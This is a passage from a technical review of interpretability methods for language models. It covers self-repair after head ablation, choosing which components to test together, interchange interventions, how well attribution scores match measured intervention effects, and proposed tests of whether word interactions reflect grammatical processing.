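Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Let S and S′ be the divisors before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a logit as

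$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of only 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this number as a rough guide. No component has to take over the head's task for this to happen.

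Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated head. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that partly erase the output of earlier heads, and erase less after an ablation. Attention heads can do the same. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the three name mover heads to two heads that usually lower the correct name's score.

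A backup and an eraser can have exactly the same interaction with the main component. In the table, the main component adds 1 to the score, and when it is ablated, the second component makes up for 0.7 of the loss.

| Second component | Neither | Main only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Eraser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Ablating the second component alone distinguishes the backup from the eraser. The score stays the same without the backup but rises by 0.7 without the eraser. Based on the interaction score alone, both would look like compensation.

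*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that on the IOI task the apparent repair comes from such opposition, which is already present in the undisturbed model. All seven heads that followed its proposed rule opposed the component it varied. It also found that replacing a component's activity with zeros shifts the component by a different amount than replacing it with the average, so the two methods act as different doses of the same intervention.

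To test the role of the repairing heads, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the heads their method had selected at their original outputs. The margin fell sharply, so those heads account for much of the repair. But this test can't distinguish backups from erasers, because a frozen backup doesn't compensate and a frozen eraser keeps subtracting. In the table, freezing either one lowers the score by 0.7 after the main component is removed.

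Self-repair makes important components look weaker in single ablations and adds negative interactions to joint ablations. Rushing and Nanda point out that because repair is incomplete, most important heads remain visible, which is often enough to find a circuit. Self-repair is a larger problem for interaction scores, since their size depends on how much the model repairs. Averaging over prompts can also mix strong repair on some tokens with none on others. Repeating the measurement with normalisation frozen would show how much of a score comes from rescaling alone.

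### Choosing which groups to test

Ablating every combination of k components takes 2ᵏ runs per prompt. Three components take eight runs, and *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) measured every combination for eight groups of three learned features. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit would take about 67 million runs. Testing only pairs takes fewer runs, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads still form 10,296 pairs.

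Random pairs are a poor starting sample when few components matter. *ApproxBrain* measured 24 random pairs of neurons outside the walking circuit, and all had an interaction of exactly zero.

If a researcher already knows some important components, the best approach is to remove them and see which others become more important. Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed. In the OR example, ablating B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 once A is gone, so removing A increases B's effect by 1. When several components are removed, the change in a candidate's effect combines its interactions of every order with the removed set. The method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, which is 284 runs per prompt for the 141 remaining heads.

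Their ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based only on the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for 16 that matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in total change to the output. Removing these groups instead of the name movers gave a rate of 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. Because the score squares each effect before comparing them, a head with a high score matters more after the removal but could be either helping or hurting.

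When there is no known starting point, ablating random combinations of components and fitting a surrogate model to the results can narrow the search, as in the Llama study. *Structure is not mechanism* tested combinations of ten units. Adding all 45 pairwise terms to a flexible additive model raised R² on unseen combinations from 0.581 to 0.790, and the strongest term was for the pair the study had already found by direct ablation. To score individual heads, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75% of the heads at once, so that a head's backups are often removed with it.

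Other methods choose groups based on the model's normal activity or connections. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by a statistical measure of synergy. Adding noise to the top quarter hurt performance more than adding it to random heads. This shows that the heads matter, but to show that they interact, the joint damage would have to be compared with their separate effects.

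*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads into communities by how they communicate. It measures how much better several models predict a random sequence the second time it appears. Ablating the five heads most clearly specialized for repetition removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the whole community removed 97.1%, while ablating the same number of heads outside it removed 2.9%. However, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating another group from the same layers, which shared half its heads with the community, removed 90.5%, so large groups need controls matched by layer as well as by size.

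*Perturbation Probing* (2026) provides weak evidence that some networks can be analyzed without a search for interactions. It measured 184 pairs of important neurons in one language model and 43 in another, found that their interactions gave no consistent correction to an additive ranking, and kept that ranking as a first approximation. The evidence is weak because the correlations behind this conclusion, 0.20 and 0.18, were computed over only 16 prompts. With so few prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

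### The information that components carry

Like masking, a joint ablation can show a joint effect for the chosen prompts, replacement and output scale. It can't identify the information involved, because ablation removes everything a component carries. Two heads might have a joint effect on the answer "Rome" because one identifies the landmark and the other signals that a city should follow, or because both help the model recognise that the text is English.

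Patching can separate these explanations by changing one property at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt to find where the model represents the language, from the Louvre prompt to find where it represents the landmark, and from a prompt with "in the country of" instead of "in the city of" to find where it represents the kind of answer. If patching a head from the Louvre prompt changes the answer but patching it from the Italian prompt does not, the head's effect depends on the landmark and not the language. Interchange interventions, which the next section covers, also check the output against the prediction of a proposed algorithm.

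The route between components also needs its own test. Component A might affect the output through component B, or A might act directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching can give the same results in both cases. Path patching changes only what A sends to a chosen component, so it can show whether A also has a direct route to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda note that finding the right paths doesn't confirm what information travels along them.

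For example, suppose two heads form an AND gate for the negative score of "not very good". One may carry the negation and the other the strength of "very good", but the four scores would be the same if the second head only helped the first find the right position. Patching in the second head's activity from "not slightly good" changes the strength but not the word positions, so the score should change only if that head carries strength.

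## Testing whether interaction scores predict the effects of interventions

Singhvi and colleagues found that grammatically close words interact slightly more than other words in GPT-2. One possible reason is that the model processes grammatically related words jointly. Three tests could prove this explanation wrong. If it is correct, interaction scores fixed in advance should predict the effects of new interventions on pairs of words. Changing the network's internal representation of the grammar, without changing the words, should also change the interactions. Finally, removing an interaction should damage behaviour that depends on grammar and leave other behaviour intact.

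### Interchange interventions

All three tests concern intermediate results inside the network. An interchange intervention checks for a particular result by replacing a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, then comparing the network's output with what a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to this partial sum. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the partial sum is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If the second partial sum replaces the first, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. To test the hypothesis, the researcher picks an internal state that might hold the partial sum, saves its activity on 4, 5 and 6, and patches it into the run on 1, 3 and 5. An output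 of 14 supports the hypothesis.

A state that held only the first number would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and a state that held the total would give 15. But a state that held the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12, so one swap can't distinguish all the hypotheses. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match on every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under a particular alignment, which pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network. A network that reaches its answers in a different way from the algorithm can answer every ordinary input correctly and still fail some swaps.

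The addition network also shows that a network can combine inputs internally without any interaction at the output. Its output is the sum of three numbers, so all interactions between them are zero, even if the network combines the first two before adding the third. The three tests below therefore examine only whether the interactions we can measure come from grammatical processing.

### First test: predicting new joint interventions

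Interaction scores come from masking words, so masking the same pair again would only check the estimate. The first test has to use interventions that played no part in calculating the scores:

1. Choose the sentences, index, stand-in and output scale, calculate the scores, and store them before running any intervention.
2. For each pair of words, patch the activity at both word positions in a middle layer, using a sentence with different words in those positions. Then patch each position alone.
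3. Subtract the sum of the two separate effects from the joint effect. The result is the pair's extra effect.
4. Using half of the sentences, fit one formula that predicts the extra effect from single-word scores and word distance, and another that also includes the interaction scores. Compare the two on the other half.

Single-word scores may predict the effects of interventions well on their own, because words with large separate effects often have large interactions too. Both formulas should also include the distance from the pair to the predicted token and the familiarity of the phrase, since these may also be related to the size of the interaction.

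Changing two activations together is likely to have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, because transformers multiply activations. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through a product of two activations. If they are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Raising the first by 1 adds 3 to the product and raising the second by 1 adds 2, but raising both adds 6, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate increases. A first-order estimate misses this extra 1 because it extrapolates from the slope at the original activations. The paper recovers it by making the first change and then recalculating the estimate for the second.

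The test needs three-way scores as well as pair scores. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exclusive or of three features, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. If random values replace the removed features, knowing any two features reveals nothing about the output. STII with a maximum order of at least 3 then gives every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair half of the three-way effect. Any two features do have a joint effect when the third is not replaced, but a researcher who stored only the pair scores from this version of STII would predict none.

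The syntax claim also requires comparing grammatically linked word pairs with unlinked pairs matched for distance, familiarity and next-token predictability. If the interaction scores do not improve predictions of intervention effects, they describe little beyond the network's response to masked text. If they do, but linked pairs show no larger extra effects than matched unlinked pairs, the network combines words for reasons other than their grammatical links.

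### Matching the score to the intervention

Three studies from 2026 compared attribution scores with measured effects inside networks. They tested scores for single features or connections, so they provide only indirect evidence about interactions. They are relevant because a score can fail the first test if it describes a different change from the one the researcher makes.

The clearest example is *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which used flyvis, a model of fruit fly motion vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons. The model has 604 classes of connection, few enough to disable each one and measure the effect on the output. Dhawan also estimated these effects with edge attribution patching, which predicts them from gradients. Dhawan removed a connection by either setting it to zero or replacing its signal with its average over other film clips.

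| Removal assumed by the score | Actual removal | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 |
| Zero | Average over other clips | 0.190 |
| Average over other clips | Average over other clips | 0.884 |

These correlations are averages over ten trained models for one behaviour, the response to a moving grating. The correlation falls from 0.900 to 0.190 when the intervention changes and the score stays the same. It is fairer to measure the effect of the mismatch by keeping the intervention fixed and changing the score, which gives 0.884 with matching baselines and 0.190 without. When a second behaviour is included, these averages become 0.872 and 0.126.

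The mismatched scores still identified the 20 connections with the largest effects well, with an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.970 for matched scores. A mismatch is likely to affect an interaction test more, because an interaction is a difference between effects and so depends on their sizes.

Dhawan also found that accurate single effects were not enough to explain the network. When Dhawan kept only the connections with the largest measured effects and set the others to zero, the model needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce the original response on at least six of eight clips. When the removed connections carried their average signal on the same clip, a search found sets that met this standard with a median of only 4.5 connections. Most of these sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the replacement signals must have supplied the information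 about the clip. Replacement averages should therefore come from other inputs.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested scores for the features of a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to classify the sentiment of film reviews using these features in GPT-2 small. They then applied SHAP, a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values, to the probe. To measure each feature's effect, they raised the activity of each of 116 features and recorded how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

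The size of the SHAP score correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural probe. For signed scores and effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. For the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much more with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their scores reflect what drives the model.

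SHAP explained the probe, whereas the effects came from GPT-2, and a feature can help a probe recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 does not use it. The low correlations therefore do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to test claims about the language model.

A second problem with the signed result for the linear probe is that the sign of a feature's average SHAP score depends largely on sampling error. A feature's score for one sentence is its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its activity and its average activity in 100 background sentences. The study averaged this score over 2,000 other sentences from the same collection, and the expected difference in average activity between two random samples is zero. The probe's weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.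 Among active features, scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects of ablation, compared with −0.31 for averaged scores.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained sparse autoencoders on a model's average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. They estimated how strongly each feature affects features in later layers, then tested the 40 strongest connections by intervention in each of 300 conversations. They did this for three kinds of autoencoder, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The estimates almost always had the right sign, but they matched the sizes of the effects less well in six-turn conversations than in two-turn ones.

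Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations accumulate higher-order effects, which their first-order estimates omit. That would be indirect evidence of interactions, but there is another possible explanation in the published formulas. The estimate multiplies the slope by the feature's activity and divides by the number of tokens in its turn, whereas the intervention adds the same fixed amount at every token. Estimates and effects would therefore not be proportional even in a linear network, and turn length varies more in conversations with more turns. Rescaling the estimates to match the intervention would remove this difference. Using smaller interventions would test the original explanation, because higher-order effects shrink faster than first-order ones as the intervention gets smaller.

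A single-query search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no clear case of such a test for Shapley interactions between words, though it could easily have missed one. The most similar test is the pruning experiment by Butler and colleagues, but its features were attention heads rather than words, and it tested the surrogate's choices with the same kind of ablation that had produced the scores.

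### Second test: changing the parse and keeping the words

Some sentences can be parsed in two ways. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if both the boy and the dog are falling, and "was" if the woman saw the boy and only the dog is falling. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used such sentences to edit BERT's internal representation of the parse.

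They trained probes to read grammatical structure from BERT's activations. A distance probe predicts the number of links between two words in the grammatical tree, and a depth probe predicts how far each word is from the root. They then used gradient descent to adjust the activations at one layer until the probe's output matched the chosen parse, and ran the later layers on the adjusted activations.

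With a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the plural parse made plural verbs more likely in the 243 sentences of this type. The increase was statistically significant at layers including 6 to 14. The method also worked on 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where one parse calls for an adverb and the other for a noun or pronoun. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although this probe also read the structure accurately. No probe produced consistent effects in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the original BERT appears to use a representation of grammatical distance, while the question-answering version may not use the grammar it encodes.

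Earlier work removed information instead of changing it. In amnesic probing, researchers suppress the part of an activation that a probe uses and check whether the output changes. Tucker and colleagues point out that this can show whether a model uses some information but not how, whereas editing the activation towards a particular parse also lets researchers predict the direction of the change in output.

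These experiments measured word probabilities, not interactions. To extend them to interactions, a researcher would calculate the edit for the complete sentence and add the same change to the activations in each of the four runs needed for a pairwise difference. If the later layers simply added the edit's effect to the effects of the words, the edit's effect would cancel out of the pairwise difference. A changed interaction on the log-odds scale would therefore mean that these layers combine the words differently after the edit.

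The two parses make opposite predictions for different pairs of words. These link counts follow a common scheme for drawing grammatical trees.

| Pair | Links in the "were" parse | Links in the "was" parse | Predicted interaction after an edit towards "were" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 1 | 3 | Stronger |
| saw, boy | 2 | 1 | Weaker |
| woman, saw | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |

The opposite predictions are useful because an edit that only disturbed the network might strengthen or weaken all three interactions together. But the predictions assume that the chosen output depends on these pairs. Masking "boy" leaves "the ___ and the dog", which is still plural, so the interaction between "boy" and "dog" may be small if the output is the choice of verb. The researcher should first check that the interactions differ in the predicted way between clear versions of the two sentences. If they don't, the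 test needs a different output or different sentences.

An edit of the same size towards an incorrect tree and an edit to a property unrelated to grammar would serve as controls. The claim fails if these controls change the interactions as much as the correct edit does. It also fails if the correct edit changes the verb but not the interactions, because BERT then uses the parse but the interactions do not depend on it.

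### Edits through pathways the network does not use

A successful edit doesn't prove that the network normally uses the edited representation. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They reply that they use their edits only to select between valid parses of ambiguous sentences. This answers the concern about the outputs, but the edited activations may still be unlike any that a real sentence produces.

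A toy example shows how such an edit can mislead. Suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural parses and −1 for singular ones, but it does not affect any later layer. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but any other value would affect a later layer. The network uses other information to select its verb.

A researcher now swaps activity along the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally. The plural sentence has the activation (1, 0) and the singular sentence has (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to the singular activation gives (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the later layer responds and the verb can change. Neither number affects the output on ordinary sentences, but the researcher appears to have found the network's representation of the parse.

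Swapping each number separately shows the problem, because neither swap has any effect. More generally, the researcher can check whether edited activations fall within the range found in real sentences. Patching a component's whole activity from another sentence is safer than patching one direction, because the component then has a value that occurs naturally, though that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the network's activity.

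The Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments as astronomically large, because a variable in the algorithm may correspond to part of a representation or to a set of representations. It uses probes and attribution scores to narrow the search. With so many candidates, some may match the algorithm by luck on the inputs used for the search, so interchange intervention accuracy should be measured on new inputs. Running the same search for an algorithm with a deliberately wrong parse would show how much accuracy the search can produce even when the algorithm is wrong.

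A powerful probe may also work out the parse itself instead of reading it from the network. Tucker and colleagues got their best results with their most complex probe. Their experiment partly guards against this problem because the edit also had to move BERT's output in the predicted direction, and there would be no reason to expect that if the probe did all the parsing itself.

### Third test: removing the interaction

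The closest precedent for the third test comes from calendar arithmetic. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave language models prompts about a meeting scheduled between two months, A and B. In each prompt, the same length of time runs from a third month, C, to a fourth, which the model has to supply. If A, B and C are January, March and May, the answer is July.

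They ran all 1,728 combinations of the three months and saved the activation φ at the last token of each prompt. They then split φ into an overall average μ, a term for each month, a term for each pair and a term for all three. The term for A and B is

$$h_{AB}=\mathbb{E}_C[\phi]-\mu-h_A-h_B,$$

where 𝔼_C is the average over all values of C. This is the dividend of A and B with independent replacement, calculated for a list of activations instead of a single output score. Arora and colleagues did not calculate Shapley scores, but their terms measure interactions in the sense used here.

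In Llama-3.1-8B, the term for A and B depended mainly on the gap between the two months. From layer 18 onward, the three-way term depended mainly on the answer. The model ranked the correct month among its three most likely predictions for 85.4% of prompts. Subtracting the term for A and B sharply reduced this share at layers 15 to 17, and subtracting the three-way term sharply reduced it from about layer 18 onward.

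The other two pair terms were also organised by the gaps between their months, but subtracting them barely changed the answers. Control experiments suggest that this organisation can arise just because two months occur in the same prompt. So in studies of syntax, too, an interaction that closely follows a meaningful structure may not contribute to the answer.

Besides removing terms, Arora and colleagues replaced the average term for one gap with the average term for a gap several months longer, and the prediction shifted towards the correspondingly later month. The replacement worked best at layers 15 to 17, where removal had also done the most damage. These results support the stronger conclusion that the model uses the gap itself, not just activity that accompanies it. Keeping only the average and the three-way term in later layers made the model more accurate than it was without intervention,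 possibly because the other terms interfere with the answer.

A version for syntax needs a task in which the answer depends on a combination of grammatically linked words. One candidate is a pair of prompts of equal length:

- "The dog has now chased the cat. The animal that did the chasing was the" should continue with "dog".
- "The dog was chased by the cat. The animal that did the chasing was the" should continue with "cat".

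The researcher would vary both animals and the form of the verb, then split the activations in the same way. Suppose each animal in the first sentence gets 3 logits for appearing there, plus 1 if it is the chaser or minus 1 if it is chased, and any unmentioned animal gets 0. Removing the interactions between the verb form and each noun would leave both mentioned animals at 3, so the model would still prefer them to all others but could no longer identify the chaser. Removing the interaction between the two nouns should change nothing, because this rule doesn't combine them.

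A suitable outcome measure compares the probability of one word across the two sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does this for words such as "ever", which are grammatical after "no student has" but not after "the student has". It patches activity between two such sentences in the language model Pythia 1B and tests whether the patch transfers the word's higher probability. In the chasing task, the equivalent measure is the probability of "dog" when the dog is the chaser, divided by its probability when the cat is the chaser. If removal succeeds, this ratio should fall to about 1.

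Removal experiments need controls to rule out the possibility that any removal of the same size would do equal damage. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such controls to study whether a model's written reasoning engages the same internal features as its direct answer. Removing the shared features greatly reduced the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. The matching was important because another control included some features that were inactive during the direct answer, and removing an inactive feature does nothing.

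Overlap between features poorly predicted the effect of removing them. When overlap was above its median, the effect of removal was also above its median in 54% of cases, versus 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues studied written reasoning, not interactions, so this is only indirect evidence about syntax.

For the chasing task, the controls would be random changes of equal size and interaction terms taken from prompts with other animals. Several results would count against the claim:

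- **The model still identifies the chaser.** The interaction may be inactive, or later layers may reconstruct it from earlier tokens. Removing it at several layers and token positions would help to separate these explanations.
- **The model no longer prefers the mentioned animals.** The removal has then damaged more than the use of grammar.
- **Removing the noun–noun term does equal damage.** The effect is then not specific to grammatically linked words.

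The researcher should also mask the words again after the removal and recalculate the interaction at the output, because the later layers are non-linear and can create a new interaction from the remaining single-word terms. If the interaction score stays high but the model can no longer identify the chaser, the score was measuring something other than the process the model needs for the task.
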